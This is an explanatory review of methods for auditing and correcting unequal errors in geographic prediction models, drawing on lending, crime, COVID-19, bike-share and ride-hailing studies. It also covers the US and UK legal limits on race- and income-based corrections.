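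Sacharidis and colleagues tried the scan test on 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America, which approved 62% of the applications. An older measure, based on the variance between cells, ranked nearly empty cells highest, including one in Iowa with five applications, all refused. At that approval rate, the chance of five refusals in a row is about 0.8%, so it is bound to happen somewhere among thousands of cells. The scan test's top-ranked cell was in northern California, with almost 8,000 applications and an approval rate of 84%.

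They also trained a model to label recorded crimes in Los Angeles as serious or not. It recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but only 51% of the nearly 3,000 serious crimes in part of Hollywood. The model classified incidents that had already happened and did not forecast where new ones would occur.

A significant region may be better served than the rest, as in California, or differ for a legitimate reason such as applicants' finances. The test uses no demographic data, so the auditor still has to look up who lives there. Because the simulation scatters hits and misses independently, one storm that breaks every light in an area can produce a significant cluster even if the forecast has no lasting bias. Repeating the search on another period would show whether the same region comes up again. For forecasts of counts, the auditor needs a version of the test built for numerical errors.

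### Testing the places people visit

These tests usually locate people by their home address, but two neighbours may spend their days in very different parts of a city. In May 2026, Lettich and colleagues extended the scan test to combinations of places. Their example is a lending model that approves 60% of applicants overall but only 40% of those who regularly visit a particular place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block.

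The method finds the places where each person stays for at least ten minutes and lays 40 grids over the map, with cells from 50 metres to one kilometre wide. Each cell size appears in five positions, which reduces the boundary problem. For every grid, it keeps up to eight cells per person, the ones that person visited on the most days. It then lists every combination of these cells that occurs in someone's routine. For each combination, it compares the model's decisions for the people who share it with the decisions for everyone else. Reshuffling the decisions among people 999 times shows how large a difference chance could produce.

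Lettich and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated residents of Atlanta, after lowering the approval rate for a group of about 400. With a gap of 20 percentage points, it detected unfairness in 45% of the datasets. With a gap of 40 points, it did so in 99.8% and found 93% of the affected people on average, but only 19% of the people it flagged belonged to the affected group. Strong unfairness also makes many partly overlapping combinations look significant. Lettich and colleagues recommend using all the grids to decide whether there is a problem, then large cells to find the general area and small ones to narrow it down.

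The method does not account for the order of visits or the routes between them, and nobody has yet tried it on real decisions. It also compares decisions without checking whether they were correct, so a significant difference could have a legitimate cause. It suits models that make predictions about individuals. To audit a district forecast this way, the auditor would first have to assign each person the forecast errors for the places where they use the service. This would require detailed movement data that many people would not want a city to hold.

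### Regression on error: the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Regression can relate error to several characteristics of a district at once. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) is a useful template. The Hub collected forecasts from more than 50 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them in its official communications. Teams submitted forecasts every week in a standard format, so the researchers could examine what each team had predicted at the time. The audit used case forecasts for 3,067 counties from 36 teams between July 2020 and October 2022.

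Each team gave seven quantiles instead of a single number. A 90% quantile of 100 means that the team saw a 90% chance of 100 cases or fewer. The researchers scored these with the pinball loss, which penalises surprises more heavily. If 120 cases occurred, 20 above that quantile, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If 80 occurred, it is 0.1 × 20 = 2. They averaged the loss over the seven quantiles, divided it by the county's population and fitted a model of this form:

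ln(expected √error) = constant + *b*₁ × Black share + *b*₂ × Hispanic share + *b*₃ × Asian share + controls

White residents are the reference group. The controls include the state, the share of residents over 65, several health conditions, the phase of the pandemic, the type of forecasting model and how far ahead it predicts. A second regression replaces the racial shares with the county's level of urbanisation.

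| Share of county population | Difference in error from white reference, whole period | Lowest phase | Highest phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | +21.6% | −8.2% | +101.8% |
| Black | −2.4% | −42.5% | +113.0% |
| Asian | −48.5% | −88.9% | +387.1% |

Errors were also 6.5% higher in small-town and rural counties, and 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan counties, than in large metropolitan ones. For Hispanic populations, the gap was 31.2% among models without mobility data and 18.5% among models with it, so biased phone panels did not widen the gap here. But the teams that used mobility data may have had better models in other ways.

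The paper describes the 21.6% as the effect of each 1% increase in a county's Hispanic population. That cannot be right, because ten such increases would multiply the error by seven. The figures make sense if the shares run from 0 to 1, so that 21.6% is the difference between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely white one. A county with a Hispanic share ten points higher would then have an error about 2% higher. These percentages apply to the square root of the error, so small differences in the error itself are roughly twice as large. The Asian figure is the least reliable, because the median county is 0.7% Asian and the regression extrapolates far beyond that.

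The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treated about 1.5 million forecasts as independent although they came from the same counties, weeks and teams. The interval for the Hispanic share, for example, runs only from 20.9% to 22.3%. An auditor who copies this design should calculate the intervals by resampling blocks of neighbouring counties.

Abrar and colleagues had no case counts by race, so their results describe counties, not Hispanic or Black patients. The outcomes were recorded cases, which depend on access to testing. The combined loss doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, and the regression did not control for the size of each county's outbreak, which tends to increase errors per resident. A city audit should add the signed error and report the gap both with and without controls, because residents experience the gap without controls,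 whatever its cause.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

An auditor who has independent data can follow each group's share through the process. Suppose two groups of districts have the same number of broken lights:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lights found by a full survey | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Residents' reports | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Forecast reports | 60 | 30 | 33% |
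| Crew visits | 60 | 20 | 25% |

Group B loses 10 percentage points in the records, about 7 in the model and about 8 in the decision rule. Comparing forecasts with reports would reveal only the loss in the model.

The auditor can check the model by comparing its errors in Group B with those of a simple average of each district's past counts. If the average is more accurate there, as it was in majority-Black parts of Chicago, the model or its inputs are probably at fault. The auditor can check the decision rule by keeping the forecasts fixed and recalculating the visits under another rule, such as allocating them in proportion to the forecast. If the recalculated visits match the forecast but the real ones do not, the auditor should find out whether dispatchers followed the rule.

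### Checking records without true incidence

For visible problems, the cheapest substitute for a full survey is to have staff inspect randomly chosen places, regardless of complaints or forecasts. If they find 30 broken lights in a district and residents had reported 12 of them, the estimated reporting rate is 40%. This method avoids the assumptions needed to estimate reporting rates from duplicate 311 reports.

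Random checks need large samples. If staff inspect 200 lights in each of two groups and find 10% and 15% broken, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. With 1,000 lights in each group, the margin falls to about 3 points. Even then, the results show only which lights were broken on the day of the visit, and inspections cannot be used to detect unreported robberies.

Existing inspection records cover more places at no extra cost, but a district with no recorded violations may still have problems, since inspectors may never have gone there. A survey can reveal private problems and unreported crimes, but people who distrust the police may also refuse to take part, and others forget incidents or misremember when they happened. Similar survey results therefore don't prove that two districts have equal crime if different kinds of people answered in each.

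A city that has only crime records can still compare similar areas, using the method that Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues published in November 2026. They dropped cells of Mexico City with fewer than 30 records, then scored how far each remaining cell's profile of 76 numbers differed from the weighted average of its 32 closest peers. They marked the 5% of cells that differed most, 53 in all, for further investigation. Of these, 45 stayed in the top 5% as they varied the number of peers from 10 to 45.

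The highest-scoring cell, in the outlying borough of Milpa Alta, had 33 recorded incidents, while its peers averaged 60. Its odd profile and low count could reflect either missing reports or a quiet area with unusual habits, and only outside evidence can show which.

Chance could also explain the high scores. The five highest-scoring cells had between 32 and 45 records each, close to the minimum of 30. A profile of 33 incidents spread over 24 hours is irregular even if victims report every crime. Changing the number of peers does not test for this, because the cell's own records stay the same. Splitting the records into odd and even years and scoring each half separately would show whether a cell's profile is persistently unusual.

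## Reducing unequal error: methods and their costs

A city can correct unequal error by changing the records, the training process, the structure of the model or the decision rule, but the correction has to match the cause. For example, a training penalty cannot add missing complaints that nobody filed.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' discounting of patrol-found crimes and the targeted sampling of phone users in Texas both change the training data and leave the model alone. Wu and Frias-Martinez built a correction for under-reporting into the model itself. Their neural network has two branches. The first predicts how many crimes will really occur in a census tract the next day, using past recorded crimes and people's movements. The second estimates the tract's reporting rate from census data. It uses poverty and unemployment for property crime, and seven characteristics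 for violent crime, including poverty and the shares of residents who were born abroad or cannot speak English. During training, the network multiplies the two results:

predicted reports = predicted true crimes × estimated reporting rate

The researchers adjust both branches, one for true crimes and one for the reporting rate, until their product matches the recorded crimes as closely as possible. To make a forecast, they drop the reporting rate and mark a tract as a hotspot if its predicted true crimes exceed the city's average for that day. A tract with four predicted crimes and a 50% reporting rate therefore ranks above one with three predicted crimes and a 100% rate, although it should produce fewer reports.

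They trained the network on seven months of 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago and tested it on the remaining five months. For each type of crime, they compared three minority groups with white residents on four fairness measures in each city, making 48 comparisons. Unfairness fell by at least 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. A penalty on differences in predicted crime per resident reduced unfairness by at least 5% in 58% of the comparisons for property crime and 71% for violent crime.

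The table shows the loss in accuracy. The F1 score combines precision (the share of marked tracts that had a recorded crime) and recall (the share of tracts with a recorded crime that the model marked). A perfect score is 1.

| F1 score | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime, no correction | 0.405 | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.362 |
| Property crime, under-reporting model | 0.386 | 0.444 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
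| Violent crime, no correction | 0.410 | 0.331 | 0.201 | 0.286 |
| Violent crime, under-reporting model | 0.366 | 0.287 | 0.151 | 0.215 |
| Violent crime, per-resident penalty | 0.372 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 0.199 |

The correction did not lower the score for property crime in Chicago, but it lowered the score for violent crime in Austin and Chicago by a quarter. The fairness results are harder to interpret because they show how often unfairness fell, not by how much. Under the paper's definition, a comparison also counts as an improvement if the gap changes direction, even if the new gap is larger.

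A more basic problem is that, as with 311 complaints, the reporting rate can't be determined from the reports alone. If poverty doubles crime and halves reporting, a richer tract might have 20 crimes and a reporting rate of 50%, while a poor one has 40 crimes and a rate of 25%. Both record 10 crimes, so a network that estimates 20 crimes and a 50% rate for each fits the data perfectly without correcting for the difference in reporting. Giving the branches different inputs does not solve this, because the past recorded crimes in the first branch already reflect reporting, and the poverty rate in the second is also related to crime.

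A correction for under-reporting should raise forecasts where people report less. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research linking under-reporting to low-income households and racially mixed communities, yet their correction reduced the share of minority residents living in predicted hotspots. Their network may have attributed high counts in poor tracts to a high reporting rate and then removed the excess. That could be right where heavy patrolling inflates the counts, but the model was meant to correct for under-reporting, which requires the opposite adjustment.

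A victim survey could supply the reporting rate from outside the model, but it would have to give rates for areas smaller than a district. In the Bogotá simulation, district-wide rates left hotspots in the wrong cells.

### Penalties during training

A penalty in the training objective avoids having to estimate missing reports. Zheng and colleagues penalised signed errors, and the fairer variant in Indianapolis penalised unequal exposure to patrols. FairST, Yan and Howe's model, penalises differences in predicted demand per resident:

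total loss = mean absolute error + λ × (size of the per-resident gap ÷ total recorded trips)

The model predicts the next hour's trips from the previous week's. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yan and Howe trained the model on bike-share trips in Seattle and rides from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas. They report smaller gaps by race, age and education, and better accuracy than models built without regard to fairness.

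Forecasts can close the gap in different ways, and the penalty does not distinguish between them. In the earlier example, people took 100 trips from North and 10 from South, and each district has half of the population. A perfect forecast has no error, but its gap is 200 − 20, or 180, so its loss is λ × 180 ÷ 110. A forecast of 55 trips in each district has no gap and an average error of 45, which gives a lower loss once λ exceeds 27.5. Forecasts of 10 in both districts or 100 in both have the same loss as the forecast of 55, although using the forecast of 10 would take cars from North and using the forecast of 100 would send many more to South.

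Later tests of the FairST approach had mixed results. When Zhao and Luo added the penalty to a standard graph network for new bike stations in New York, the per-resident gap fell from 2.28 to 1.71 and the average error fell slightly. In the crime study, a similar penalty more than halved the F1 score for violent crime in Austin. In a test on Hong Kong traffic, FairST reduced one network's average error from 1.96 to 1.86, but the gap between regions' percentage errors widened from 1.61 to 1.87. FairST equalises predictions rather than errors, which makes little sense for traffic per resident.

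The Hong Kong test comes from Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FairTP*, who argue that a model can be fair at one moment and unfair soon afterwards as traffic changes. Their method, which uses no demographic data, labels each road sensor after every training batch. The label is 1 ("benefit") if the sensor's percentage error is below a threshold and 0 ("sacrifice") if it is above. The threshold comes from the ordinary model's error at the same stage of training. The method adds up each sensor's labels across batches. One penalty reduces the differences between these totals, and another reduces the differences between regions' percentage errors. Every three batches, the method also picks 200 sensors for the next stage of training, favouring sensors that did badly and regions with few sensors in the current sample.

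Xia and colleagues applied the method to seven traffic models, using data from 938 sensors in Hong Kong and 716 in California. The gap between regions shrank for every model in both places. The largest fall was in Hong Kong, from 1.87 to 0.82. This is a 56% reduction, which they report as a 129% improvement because they divide the change by the new value.

The mean absolute error fell for all seven models in California, but rose by 2% to 6% for three of them in Hong Kong. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose for six of the seven models in Hong Kong. In a separate comparison using one of the models, choosing sensors repeatedly instead of using a fixed sample narrowed the regional gap by 15% in Hong Kong and 19% in California, but raised the average error by 9% and 19% respectively.

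The claim to fairness over time is limited because the method balances sensors over only three training batches, and it performed worse when Xia and colleagues lengthened that period. Balance over three batches does not show that neighbourhoods get equally good forecasts over a month. The labels also ignore the sign of the error, so a road whose traffic the model always under-predicts can have the same total as one whose over- and under-predictions cancel out.

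Lin and colleagues also work without demographic data, penalising the variance of errors across places and times. They state the acceptable cost in advance, as a limit on the new model's average error:

new mean absolute error ≤ δ × original mean absolute error

If δ is 1.05, the fairer model may have up to 5% more error. Officials can debate this number more easily than a penalty weight.

### Changing how districts share information

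Zhuang and colleagues tried to correct the graph network's links, which can spread the same error through a whole part of the city. Their model adjusts the distance-based links after each round of training:

new link = link based on distance × attention weight based on residuals

The attention weight comes from a small set of calculations that the model learns from the residuals of all the districts. If two neighbours have a link of 0.8 and an attention weight of 0.25, the new link is 0.2, and each neighbour has less influence on the other's forecast. The researchers also added terms to the training objective that penalise clustered or uneven residuals. They used racial data only after training, to check the results.

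They tested three versions of the method on each of four networks, using ride-hailing trips between Chicago's 77 zones from September to December 2019. They report a 48% improvement in fairness and a 9% increase in error. These figures match averages over three measures of fairness and two of error. The generalised entropy index, which measures how unevenly residuals are distributed, fell by 18%. The scaled disparity index, which relates residuals to race, fell by 47%, and Moran's I fell by 80%. The mean absolute error rose by 7% and a percentage measure of error by 12%.

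The 80% average fall in Moran's I is inflated because some values became negative. With one network, Moran's I went from 0.064 to −0.034, which counts as a fall of 153% although both values are close to zero. Measuring the distance from zero instead gives an average fall of 54%, which would lower the headline improvement from 48% to about 40%.

Results also varied widely around the averages. In the best case, the disparity index fell from 0.316 to 0.007 while the mean absolute error rose by less than 1%. Another version reduced the index from 0.337 to 0.056 but raised the error by 35%. The index fell in all 12 tests, which is good evidence that the method can reduce a racial pattern without using racial data, at least in Chicago.

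Reducing the clustering of errors might not work as well in a less segregated city. If a disadvantaged group lives in scattered pockets, errors could look random on the map and still fall mostly on that group. Adding random error to every forecast would also reduce clustering without making it easier for anyone to get a car.

### Changing the decision

The remaining methods change what a city or company does with its forecasts. *FiSH* (Deepak P, 2021) changes which hotspots officials choose without altering the hotspot detector. It searches a ranked list of hotspots for sets that combine strong statistical evidence with a population similar to the whole area's. It then offers officials several sets, ranging from the strongest evidence to the closest demographic match.

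There are 15,504 ways to choose five hotspots from a list of 20. In a test on survey data from 10,000 people in India, the method selected low-income hotspots, balancing them by caste and religion. Checking every combination took almost two hours, while the method found similar sets in 23 seconds.

Demographic balance makes more sense for a burden, such as police stops, than for help. If one caste is much poorer than the others, a balanced list of poverty hotspots will leave out some of the people most in need. Deepak P leaves the choice to officials and suggests that policing may need closer balance than disease control, where medical evidence can justify concentrating on one group.

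FairGIN, the bike-station model that Zhao and Luo published in August 2026, combines a training penalty with a change to the decision. In each round of training, it hides the trip history of 15% of existing stations, so that the model learns to make predictions for proposed stations, which have none. A penalty reduces the gap in predicted demand per resident between higher- and lower-income areas. Planners then rank the sites by:

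score = predicted demand + bonus if the area's median income is below the city's

In New York, 52% of the 312 candidate stations were in lower-income areas. The table shows the share of chosen stations in those areas when the bonus was 0.2.

| Basis for choosing | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted demand | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Random choice | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Predicted demand plus bonus | 60% | 55% | 53% |

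According to the paper, the rankings with and without the bonus use the same predicted demand, so the whole increase from 20% to 60% should come from the bonus. Training the forecast with the fairness penalty had already narrowed the average gap, but the forecast still put only two lower-income sites in its top ten.

Other figures in the paper make even this conclusion uncertain. The average predicted demand at the chosen lower-income stations is 1.84 without the bonus, 2.31 with random choice and 2.47 with the bonus. If both rankings used the same forecast, the ranking without the bonus would pick the lower-income stations with the highest predictions, so its average could not be the lowest. Either these figures measure something other than average predicted demand, or the rankings used different forecasts, in which case the bonus would explain only part of the increase.

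The paper is also unclear about how the penalty affects the forecast. It reports in one passage that removing the penalty widens the gap from 1.14 to 1.93, but in another that the gap grows by only 0.47, to 1.61. It also reports a 2.2% rise in error both for removing the penalty and for adding it.

The ranking was sensitive to the bonus in a smaller test with 16 stations. The bonus raised the number of top-ten stations in lower-income areas from six, which was close to those areas' share of the candidates, to ten. One of these stations had a predicted demand of −0.183 on a normalised scale, and the bonus raised its score to 0.017, above a higher-income station at 0.007.

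The average error in this test was 1.113 at lower-income stations and 0.343 at the others, so planners would apply the bonus where the forecast is least reliable. Half of the stations in the lower-income group were in tracts without a census income figure but still received the bonus.

In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed both the demand forecast and the rule for moving idle cars. They trained the forecast to reduce differences in error between areas, then used demographic weights when deciding where to send cars. In simulations based on real trips, the standard deviation of waiting times fell by about 6.5%, and the average wait fell by 0.5%. These gains are small, but they are in waiting times, which riders notice, whereas most of the studies assess only the forecast. The combined result does not show how much each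 change contributed.

### Fairness in the forecast or in the rule

Correcting the forecast has practical advantages when several decisions depend on it. Uber's travel-time forecasts affect routes, prices and arrival times, so one correction can improve all three. A rule applied afterwards would have to compensate for the same error in each decision. A flat bonus for every low-income district would not account for how far the model was wrong in each district. Zhao and Luo also argue that a correction after prediction cannot change income-related bias that the model has learned in its representation of a place.

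Some decisions also happen too fast for anyone to deliberate over. A platform that moves cars every few minutes needs a forecast that works equally well across the city, because no official will review each move.

The first argument for a separate rule is that it keeps the meaning of the forecast clear. If a model predicts 48 trips from a district that usually has 10, a manager needs to know whether 48 is an expectation or a target. A planner might accept a target as a reason to build a station, but the person loading bikes onto a truck tomorrow needs the expected number. A forecast that mixes the two will be wrong for one of them. Mixing them also makes auditing harder, because a residual no longer shows whether the model made a mistake or followed a policy.

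A stated rule is easier to dispute and change. A council could require half of new stations to go to areas below the median income, publish the effect on expected ridership and revise the share after a year. Zhao and Luo note that planners can adjust their bonus without retraining the model. But a quota would be clearer than a bonus, because few residents could work out what adding 0.2 to a score would do.

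A visible bonus can attract opposition that a penalty hidden in a training objective would avoid. But residents have a stronger interest in knowing how a city divides its services than officials have in avoiding an argument. A public rule also needs enforcement, or staff may quietly ignore it.

Whether to change the forecast or the allocation rule depends on what is wrong. If a model under-predicts trips that people actually take, as the Chicago networks did, developers should correct the forecast, because the error serves no purpose. If a city wants to give poorer areas more than their current use would justify, it should state that in the rule. Suppressed demand falls between these cases, because an estimate of unmet need is a forecast but rests on assumptions about access that cannot be tested with trip records. Developers should publish that estimate separately, next to expected use,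 so that planners can decide how much weight to give it.

### Accuracy scored against biased records

Many of these studies report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If the records used to measure accuracy are biased, the trade-off may not exist, or may be worse than it looks.

In the earlier example, East and West each have 100 broken street lights, and residents report 60 in East and 30 in West. The table compares three forecasts with the number of lights reported and the number actually broken.

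| Forecast (East, West) | Average error against reports | Average error against true incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 | 0 | 55 |
| 60, 60 | 15 | 40 |
| 100, 100 | 55 | 0 |

The second forecast improves both fairness and accuracy, but a study based only on the reports would show a gain in fairness and a loss of accuracy. The third forecast is exactly right, but the same study would rate it the worst.

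But if West really has only 30 broken lights and residents report every one, the same corrections send crews to look for faults that don't exist. The scores against the reports would be the same if residents had left some faults unreported, so a loss of accuracy is not evidence that a correction worked.

Wu and Frias-Martinez acknowledge this problem. A tract with a low reporting rate may be a hotspot for true crime but not for recorded crime, and their test would count correctly predicting that hotspot as a mistake. Without data on true crime, they cannot tell how much of the fall in F1 is real. Their fairness results have the same limitation, because a "false positive" in their data is a tract where police recorded no crime, whether or not any occurred.

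Zhao and Luo's accuracy test is somewhat better because it compares predictions with trips from new stations after they opened. The lack of a station no longer hides demand there, though price and other barriers still can. But the test can't check forecasts for places where the operator chose not to build, because there are no trips to compare them with, and suppressed demand may be greatest in those places.

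Independent data can show whether a correction helps, as inspectors' ratings did for Balachandar and colleagues' forecasts in New York.

Even when the records are good, making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy, but the loss need not be large. Zheng and colleagues narrowed the gap in Chicago with almost no change in average error. Zhuang and colleagues found a few cases where fairness and one of their accuracy measures improved together. They suggest that many models can fit the same data about equally well, so developers can sometimes choose a fairer one with little loss of accuracy.

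### Legal limits on corrections

American courts review classifications by race much more strictly than classifications by income. When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, so the body must show a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A city that gave districts a bonus because most of their residents were Black would probably have to pass the same test. A city that based the bonus on income would usually need only a rational reason, because the Court declined to treat wealth as a suspect category like race in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973).

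A training penalty like Zheng and colleagues' is harder to classify legally, because it uses the racial make-up of districts only during training. Courts have not settled whether a public body that did this would be classifying people by race. The question does not arise for FairTP or for Zhuang and colleagues' network, although checking whether they reduced a racial gap still requires demographic data. Using that data to measure errors by race carries much less legal risk than distributing services by race.

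Federal pressure to correct unintended gaps weakened in 2025. Disparate-impact rules restrict practices that harm one racial group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April, Executive Order 14281 made enforcing these rules a low priority for federal agencies. In December, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which apply to police forces and other bodies that it funds. Residents cannot enforce such regulations themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that Title VI gives individuals no right to sue over unintended effects.

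A 2003 Illinois law still forbids state and local government bodies from using criteria that have a racially discriminatory effect, so a service in Chicago could face a claim in state court. The executive order also did not repeal the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

Using income as a substitute for race is also risky. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria, including geographic targeting, can be unlawful if chosen for their racial effect. A city that adopts an income bonus to improve access for poorer residents should record that reason and show that the bonus serves it.

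In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects people from racial discrimination but does not make income a protected characteristic. It also requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect racial equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A police force that never tests its crime forecasts for unequal error could face a similar challenge.
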